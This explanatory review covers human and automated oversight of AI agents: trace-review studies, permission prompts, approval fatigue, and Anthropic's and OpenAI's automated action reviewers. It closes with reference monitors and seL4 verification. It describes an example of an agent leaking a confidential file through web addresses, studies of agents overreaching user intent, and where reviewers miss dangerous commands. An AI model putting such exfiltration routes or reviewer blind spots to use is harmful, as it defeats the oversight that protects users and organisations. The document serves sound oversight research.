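The longer video improved people's understanding, according to a short test. But those who watched it wrote letters with more errors (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations) and accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also found the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much.

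This result could easily be due to chance or have another cause. In a pilot study with eight people, the result was the opposite: those who learned how the assistant worked accepted faulty suggestions at half the rate of the others. In the main study, 67% of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on which suggestions people accepted, but with 48 participants they could have missed one.

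The cruise control and writing assistant results probably differ partly because the knowledge was relevant to only one of the failures. A driver who knows when cruise control will not brake knows when to brake. Knowing that a language model produces several suggestions and a filter removes some of them doesn't help anyone spot a misspelled word. Knowing that a web address can carry data is like the driver's knowledge, because someone reviewing the office assistant's actions can use it directly to decide what to look for.

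### Following the steps an agent took

People reviewing an agent's work usually rely on a trace, a record of the agent's steps and the reasons it gave for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how the design of a trace affects whether people find errors. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Each of their three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

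In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to do at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

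In the second study, participants had to decide whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The study tested three ways of summarising the agent's trace: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required together with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
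|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so the checklist may have done well because its tasks were easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could happen with the office assistant, since a flowchart reading "search file store, check supplier's prices, email summary" would look sensible even if the web addresses contained a confidential file.

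For the third study, the researchers added the checklist, the assumptions and links between them to the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface, at 77% compared with 73%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

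People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds without it. But people who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than without it, at 3.6. The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the one for the difference in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

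The new interface's checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A checklist based on records the agent cannot write, such as the addresses that passed through the company's network, might have worked better.

### How developers oversee coding agents

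Those participants knew that their job was to judge the agent's answers, and had time set aside for it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, wanted to know what people do at work. They interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, and identified four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and instructions in advance, for example by listing commands the agent must never run;
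- planning the work together with the agent and splitting it into small pieces;
- monitoring the agent while it works;
- reviewing the results afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely monitored agents as they worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers gave the agents small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to check. One developer read and approved every line the agent wrote, but many relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd.

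Some also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer had used an agent to build a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said all the lines "looked legit". This supports the view that understanding matters for oversight, although this developer lacked knowledge of Go rather than of the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that oversight in practice relies on such shortcuts rather than "exhaustive awareness", and that these are necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to follow in full. This fairly describes what the developers did, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. A plan is a poor guide if the agent departs from it, and tests catch only the failures somebody thought to test for.

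The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. This was partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to talk. The other five developers described similar experiences. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. People who give agents longer tasks may have to monitor them more closely.

Setting limits in advance is the form of oversight that depends most directly on knowing what an agent can do, but some developers knew little about this. One relied on the default settings, and another used an agent that a different team had configured. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of first-time users, misunderstood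 when and why they needed to take over. People who learn about an agent by watching it will have trouble learning about abilities it hasn't used yet.

### How a system decides and what it can do

These experiments gave people different kinds of knowledge, which would answer different questions about the office assistant.

| Kind of knowledge | Example question | Experiments that varied it |
|---|---|---|
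| How the system decides | Why did it search the file store before the web? | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues; Rismani and colleagues |
| When it makes mistakes | Which suppliers' prices does it get wrong? | Bansal and colleagues |
| What it did | Which files did it open before it fetched that page? | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| What it can do | Could it send a file to a stranger without using email? | None of these |

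The claim that reviewers must understand what actions an agent can take concerns the last row of the table. The disappointing results in the first row don't refute it, because someone can know exactly how a model weighs its inputs without knowing which systems it is connected to. But the results do undermine a common argument for the claim, that more understanding of any kind must improve oversight. Explanations take up attention, and they can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

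Knowledge of what an agent can do might have the same drawbacks. A reviewer who has to read descriptions of 200 tools before opening a log could be as distracted as the participants who saw the price formula. In the apartment experiments, a short warning about the relevant fact removed most of the harm. A similar warning for the office assistant would tell the reviewer that the assistant opened a confidential file shortly before requesting an unusually long web address. The reviewer could act on this without knowing everything the assistant can do, although the warning's designer would still need to know that data can be leaked through a web address.

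In the code review experiment with employees' holidays, more people found the famous flaw than the obscure one, which is indirect evidence that knowing what is possible helps. But the researchers did not teach a group of reviewers about the obscure flaw for comparison, so the famous one may have been easier to see for other reasons. There is also little research on how people respond to different kinds of AI error. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared patterns of error.

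### An experiment on the size of the action surface

A direct test would vary what the agent can do while keeping its errors the same. Researchers could recruit IT staff and randomly assign each of them to review one of three versions of the office assistant:

- the original, with four tools;
- one with sixteen extra tools that only look up public information, such as the weather;
- one with the four original tools and a shell.

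Each reviewer would read a description of their version and then review the same log, in which the assistant used only the four original tools. The log would contain a few planted errors, including a confidential file leaked through web addresses. If reviewers of the second version caught fewer errors than reviewers of the first, the number of tools would be the cause. If only reviewers of the third version did worse, the breadth of what the assistant could do would be a more likely cause.

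Half of each group would also get the one-page table of private sources and outward channels. Before the review, participants would take a short quiz on which effects their assistant could cause. The researchers could then see whether a larger surface lowered people's understanding, and whether the table improved both their understanding and their ability to catch errors. They would also need to count false alarms, because people who have just read about leaks may report everything that looks unfamiliar.

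The experiment would have to be much larger than the trace studies. If half the reviewers of the original assistant caught the leak, and adding a shell reduced this to 35%, the researchers would need about 170 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference using that error alone.

Because everyone would review the same log, the experiment would leave out the new ways an assistant with a shell can go wrong in real use. If reviewers did equally well with all three versions, it would show that unused abilities don't distract people, but not that an assistant with a shell is as easy to oversee as one without. A second experiment could plant errors that involve the shell.

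Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this with human reviewers. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, come closest. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, they randomly chose, with equal odds, to have the proposal reviewed or let it go ahead, so they could estimate how much a review at that point changed the final result. In a simulated online shop, reviews improved the agent's success at several kinds of order handling. In another set of tests, the effect varied with the agent and the ability involved. But the reviewers were AI models, so the results don't show what a person would have noticed. The same method could work with people, and would show which of an agent's actions are most worth reviewing.

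## Approving actions one at a time: people compared with automated reviewers

Many agents, especially those that write software, pause before a risky action and ask a person for approval. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving most of these decisions to a second AI model, and Anthropic compared its reviewer with more than a thousand people. The automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the people did. What this implies about human understanding depends on why the people let the commands through.

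### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The office assistant might ask "Fetch this web page?" and show the address, while a coding agent usually shows a command. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than almost any other format. They usually leave out the command's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. A command that runs a setup script looks routine,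 but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another, because it runs code stored in that folder. They found that an automated reviewer made better decisions when it could see what a command had done in a trial run.

Prompts also leave out the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

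When a person clicks "allow", the software treats the click as consent to everything the action does, which is reasonable only if the person knows what that is. Some systems also treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against this, because people may keep approving out of fatigue.

### App permissions on Android phones

Android users once faced a similar decision. Before installing an app, they saw a list of what it would have permission to do, such as reading their contacts or sending text messages, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online. They also interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps.

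About 17% of both survey respondents and interviewees looked at the permissions when installing an app. Among the interviewees, 42% didn't know the list of permissions existed. In a survey quiz on three randomly chosen permissions, only 3% of people got all three right. Even when interviewees explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, they were right 39% of the time on average.

Felt and colleagues came very close to asking about an action surface when they asked each interviewee whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 (36%) answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. The most common mistake was to think that an app could send texts when it couldn't. Some people assumed that permission to use the internet or to see the phone's status covered texting. Android had a separate permission for sending texts,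 so to rule texting out, a user had to know that this permission existed and that the app lacked it. Even an interviewee with some experience of Android development got this wrong.

Felt and colleagues conclude that users need to know which permissions an app lacks in order to understand the ones it has. People misread single permissions when they didn't know the full list, which gives some support to the claim that overseers need a complete model. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and they recommended cutting the number of warnings until people could remember them all. They also thought a minority of users could warn the rest in app reviews, since about a fifth of the interviewees paid attention to permissions and understood them reasonably well.

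### Prompts that explain the consequences

A prompt to approve a single action avoids part of this difficulty, because the person has to judge only what the agent is about to do. Hossain and colleagues tested whether adding information to these prompts improves decisions. Each of their 80 volunteers saw one type of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
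|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

People understood more and approved fewer forbidden requests as the prompts became more informative. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Stating their combined consequence seemed to help a little more, but with 20 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. These results are better evidence for the value of understanding than the apartment-price experiments, because the prompts described the effects of an action rather than how a system reached its decisions. Participants didn't need to know what else the agent could do, which suggests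 that overseers need an adequate model of the agent rather than a complete one.

The better prompts, which stated the consequence, took about twice as long to answer as those with the short description. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Participants also had good reason to stay alert because half of the requests were forbidden, whereas a developer might see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

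People may also understand a request and approve it anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

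People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. People in this group approved 46% of the seven. A third group set their own rules beforehand, mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw.

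Not all of these approvals were mistakes. More than four in five people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. The result is still a problem for designs that rely on an automated reviewer to find risky actions and a person to stop them, because the person can approve actions the reviewer correctly flagged.

### The Claude Code experiment

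Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment comparing this automated reviewer with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

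The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers had stopped.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

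If a refusal by either the person or the automated reviewer were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone, and it requires a person to answer a prompt for every command. People refused 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, where a second check would have been most useful, compared with 15% of those it caught. The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way with an automated reviewer in place. In practice, they might rely on it and become less careful, or they might take more care because they had fewer prompts to answer.

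### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to review requests less carefully as their number grows. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so some of the decline could come from differences between the testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

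*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than an experiment on people, to argue that a reviewer who tires can do better with fewer requests. Anthropic's figures illustrate how this could work. If a filter passed on so few prompts that people kept catching 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, they would stop 8.5% of all dangerous commands even if the filter passed on only half of them. That is more than the 5% they stop when they see every prompt and are tired.

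Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. As in code review, they may not have been looking for danger, or may not have recognised it. They may also have cared little about what happened in a test environment. The experiment can't separate these causes.

### What users approve and allow in practice

In Anthropic's data on ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for routine commands, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate does not by itself mean that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, which many users can judge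 more easily than a command.

Of the developers surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, and 98% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. Read-only access protects files from changes, but each of the office assistant's four leaks starts with reading something.

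Claude Code lets people write rules that allow certain commands to run without an approval prompt. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code. A rule that allows any Python command permits almost anything in practice, though it looks like permission to use one tool. A Python program can delete files, read stored passwords or start other programs.

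This 43% is more direct evidence about comprehension than the approval rate is. Someone may approve a prompt without reading it, whereas writing a rule is a deliberate decision that people can take their time over. Users who wanted no prompts could have allowed every command, as the 5% did. The 43% instead chose a rule that looks narrower, which suggests that at least some of them believed it was. They would then be making an error like the one in the cockpit, believing in a restriction that the software doesn't impose. Paying closer attention to prompts wouldn't help them, because the rule stops those prompts from appearing.

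Some of these users surely knew what their rules allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users set up broad rules for convenience. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users within OpenAI had also allowed every command that begins with "python". People who work at an AI company probably know what Python can do. The 43% is therefore an upper limit on how many interpreter-rule users misunderstood their own settings, and a short quiz could show how many did.

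### Limits of the comparison

The experiment is good evidence that people click through prompts, but weaker evidence about what a well-prepared reviewer could do. The testers worked on unfamiliar code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer protecting their own project might look more carefully and would know which files matter. Most importantly, no group first learned what the agent could do, so the experiment can't show whether people with that understanding would have stopped more of the commands.

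Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results when it announced the new default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

The experiment's published results don't include a false alarm rate for people or the automated reviewer. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's earlier tests provide some reassurance, since the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but the sample is small and those cases may be harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command.

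Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. These figures fit the experiment, but they don't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users who choose manual approval may do different work.

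### How the automated reviewers work

Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't check every action. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a review, partly because developers can inspect the edits afterwards. It can also skip review for actions allowed by a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a particular test. The reviewer checks most other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

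A quick first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information more carefully. This second check cut false alarms to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed in the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or sending information to places the user hasn't named. Anthropic distinguishes hard rules, which a user's request cannot override, from soft rules, which don't apply if the user specifically asks for the action. The rule against sending secrets outside the organisation is hard. The rule against overwriting a shared project's history is soft, so the agent may overwrite it if the user directly asks for that, but a request to "clean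 up the repo" isn't specific enough.

In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, the Codex agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

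OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what its reviewer sees and when it gives up, which differ somewhat from Anthropic's design.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results |
| What it does not see | The agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls | The agent's hidden reasoning |
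| After a single block | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It withholds tool results because they may contain malicious instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks relevant facts. If the office assistant put a confidential file's text into a web address, a reviewer built this way would see the file's name, the unusual address and the employee's original request, but not the file's contents. OpenAI's reviewer could compare the address with the contents, but it would also have to read text that a stranger might have written.

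People can still take part in either system. A Claude Code user can write a rule that always requires an approval prompt for certain actions. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. If Claude Code's reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, but warns users not to treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. OpenAI notes that its reviewer does not check actions that stay within the sandbox.

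### Whether the need for understanding has disappeared or moved

These results could mean that oversight can succeed without human comprehension. The automated reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, whether or not that person understood them. Auto mode also protects people who misunderstand their settings, because it ignores broad interpreter rules while it is on. At OpenAI, a user in the illustrative sample would have had to review three requests instead of 720. If the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, users' poor understanding may matter much less than it used to.

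Another reading is that the automated reviewer and the people who write its rules are now the ones who need to understand what the agent can do. Auto mode ignores those interpreter rules because Anthropic's engineers knew what interpreters can do and listed them, though they admit the list will never be complete. The company also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to look for failures. Engineers then improved the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that knowing an action's consequences helps an automated reviewer, much as it helped the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

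Companies that use these agents must also supply some of this understanding. By default, Anthropic's reviewer trusts only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it. Administrators can list other trusted places in ordinary sentences, which Anthropic suggests writing as if for a new engineer. An administrator who lists a storage location without realising that outsiders can read it gives the reviewer false information. Administrators also need to know that an individual developer's exceptions can override the company's soft rules but not its hard ones.

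The evidence fits the second reading better, though it doesn't show how much of the understanding has to come from people. A capable model may know what Python can do without anyone writing it down. Anthropic could test this by removing the block rules and measuring how many more dangerous commands its reviewer allowed, but it hasn't published such a test.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of this one. Users, however, know what they want but may not know what a command does. Approval may therefore work better if the system asks users whether they want a particular result and the automated reviewer works out whether a command would produce it.

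That would still leave people dependent on a reviewer whose behaviour they can't fully check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that an automated reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. Even where users can edit the reviewer's rules, an AI model has to interpret them for each action, and nobody can check every possible interpretation the way Rushby checked his small autopilot model.

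## Small trusted cores and formal verification

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Operating systems had grown too large for anyone to check completely, yet everything on a computer depended on them. The researchers stopped trying to understand the whole system and instead designed it so that security depended on one small part. This became known as the trusted computing base, which consists of everything whose failure could break the system's security policy. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on it, whether or not it deserves trust. The rest of the system can be large and confusing, because nothing it does can break the policy.

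### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of experts how to make this safe. Their report, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumes that a user may be hostile and able to run any program. It recommends a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The monitor must meet three requirements:

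- Nobody can tamper with it, since an attacker who could change the monitor could switch off its protection.
- It checks every access. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the second requirement or makes the right decisions.

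Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system did not itself qualify as the monitor, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

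Anderson also doubted that hiring people to attack a system could show it was secure. If they fail, the owner learns only that those particular people did not break in, and at the time no such team was known to have failed. The same objection applies to overseeing an agent through testing alone.

### Keeping the trusted part small

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Three of them help explain how a small core reduces what people need to understand.

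Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Mistakes that let an intruder in don't show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't try improper ways of getting access. Somebody has to inspect the design line by line to find them, which is practical only if the design is small.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The office assistant's permission layer had this weakness when one approval unblocked outside email for a whole session.

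Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access they need for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. If only one program can read the payroll, someone investigating a payroll leak can start with that program.

The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a rating scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. People called it the Orange Book after the cover of its final draft, which Schafer dates to August 1983 in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*. Its ratings ran from D up to A1. For the two highest, B3 and A1, the trusted computing base had to meet the reference monitor requirements, and its designers had to minimise its complexity and leave out anything not needed for security. A1 added a formal specification of the design and a proof that the design met the security policy.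 A vendor therefore could not reach the top ratings by adding security features to a complicated system.

### Where the trusted part ends

The trusted computing base depends on the policy. If the company only wants to stop its office assistant from changing files, it must trust the file store's permission checks and the operating system beneath them. If it also wants to keep confidential files from reaching outsiders, it must trust the software that checks emails and web requests and the process that marks files as confidential. If the IT reviewer can approve exceptions, the company must trust the reviewer's judgement too.

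An automated reviewer that can approve exceptions also belongs to the trusted part. Nobody can yet analyse an AI model completely, so the reviewer fails Anderson's third requirement. It can still prevent a great deal of harm, as it did in the Claude Code experiment, but the company would have a measured success rate instead of a guarantee.

### How seL4's developers verified it

The best-known attempt to give such a guarantee is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can cause almost any kind of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs outside it, including the software that controls most devices. A program can use a resource only if it holds a "capability", a token that identifies the resource and grants rights over it.

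In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel behaves as specified. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The table shows how each level describes one task, choosing which program runs next.

| Level | Lines | How it chooses the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle |
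| Executable specification | 13,000 | Search the queues in order of priority and take the first program that is ready |
| C code | 8,700 | Do the same with the data structures the real kernel uses |

They then proved that each level "refines" the one above it, meaning that everything the lower level can do is something the upper level allows. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours:

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

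The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification rules out. To prove this, Klein and colleagues defined when a lower-level state matches an upper-level state. They then showed that, from any pair of matching states, every lower-level step has a corresponding upper-level step that leads to matching states again, so the two levels stay matched however long the kernel runs.

Rushby's autopilot model had few enough states for his program to search them all. A kernel has far too many, so Klein and colleagues wrote the proof themselves in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step.

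The proof about the kernel holds whatever the other programs on the computer do, whether they are harmless, faulty or malicious. Klein and colleagues modelled those programs as able to change anything they have access to, in any way. An AI agent could be one of these programs, and the proof would hold even if nobody understood the agent.

### The size of the proof and the effort it took

The original seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long, more than twenty lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and gives the effort spent on each part.

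| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Checking the compiled program against the C code | 2 |

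The kernel and its original correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, and the proof took about nine times as much effort as the kernel. Trustworthy Systems puts the total at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team could build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years by reusing the methods and tools.

They put the cost at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding security certification that gives weaker assurance. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, and the later paper corrects this as an "embarrassing typo".

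Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through early use of the kernel. Many were simple typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed design errors, so the specifications needed checking as well as the code.

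Re-verifying the kernel after a change can also take a lot of work. Small optimisations took little effort to verify again, but one new feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure, so the team also proved integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn data without permission. The team proved both properties for the abstract specification, then used refinement to carry the results over to the C code. Proving integrity this way took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was about a tenth of the effort a direct proof would have taken.

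To state these properties, the team sorted programs and data into groups and drew a diagram of which groups may read, write or send messages to which others. One group can contain thousands of objects, so the diagram can be far simpler than the permissions it represents. For this system, the team proved that an untrusted program never gains more authority than the diagram gives it, provided the diagram meets a few conditions, such as not letting any group pass rights to another. No algorithm can settle such questions for every possible system.

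Confidentiality is harder to define, because nothing visible happens when a program obtains a secret. The definition compares two imaginary runs of the computer that start out the same in everything that is allowed to affect the observing program, but differ in everything else, including the secret. If the observing program could ever detect a difference between the runs, the secret has leaked.

This test exposed a leak through the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which program runs next. One program's activity could affect the scheduler's choices, and another program could learn about that activity from the timing of its own turns. The team changed the scheduler so that isolated groups of programs take turns in a fixed order.

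The proofs also revealed other ways for information to pass between programs. Some of these surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years and probably knew it as well as anyone did. Klein and colleagues note that reading the abstract specification isn't enough to convince a reader that the kernel is secure.

### What the proofs take for granted

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, worked correctly. It assumed the same of the hardware, 600 lines of low-level assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of caches, which are small stores of fast memory. For some processors, the team later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program itself.

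The security proofs also require that devices cannot write directly to memory and that the permissions were set up as the diagram describes. For confidentiality, interrupts (signals from devices that make the processor pause its current work and respond) must also be off, except those from the timer.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long something takes. For example, a program may run slightly faster or slower depending on what another program has left in a shared cache. In 2026, Sison described ongoing work to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks, which also depends on hardware support.

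The team has kept extending the proofs to new processors. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of the year, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the company Proofcraft has finished it. But the guarantees still vary by processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs of correct compilation for an older 32-bit Arm design and for 64-bit RISC-V, but not for 64-bit Arm. Users of 64-bit Arm therefore still have to trust a compiler that Heiser calls "likely buggy".

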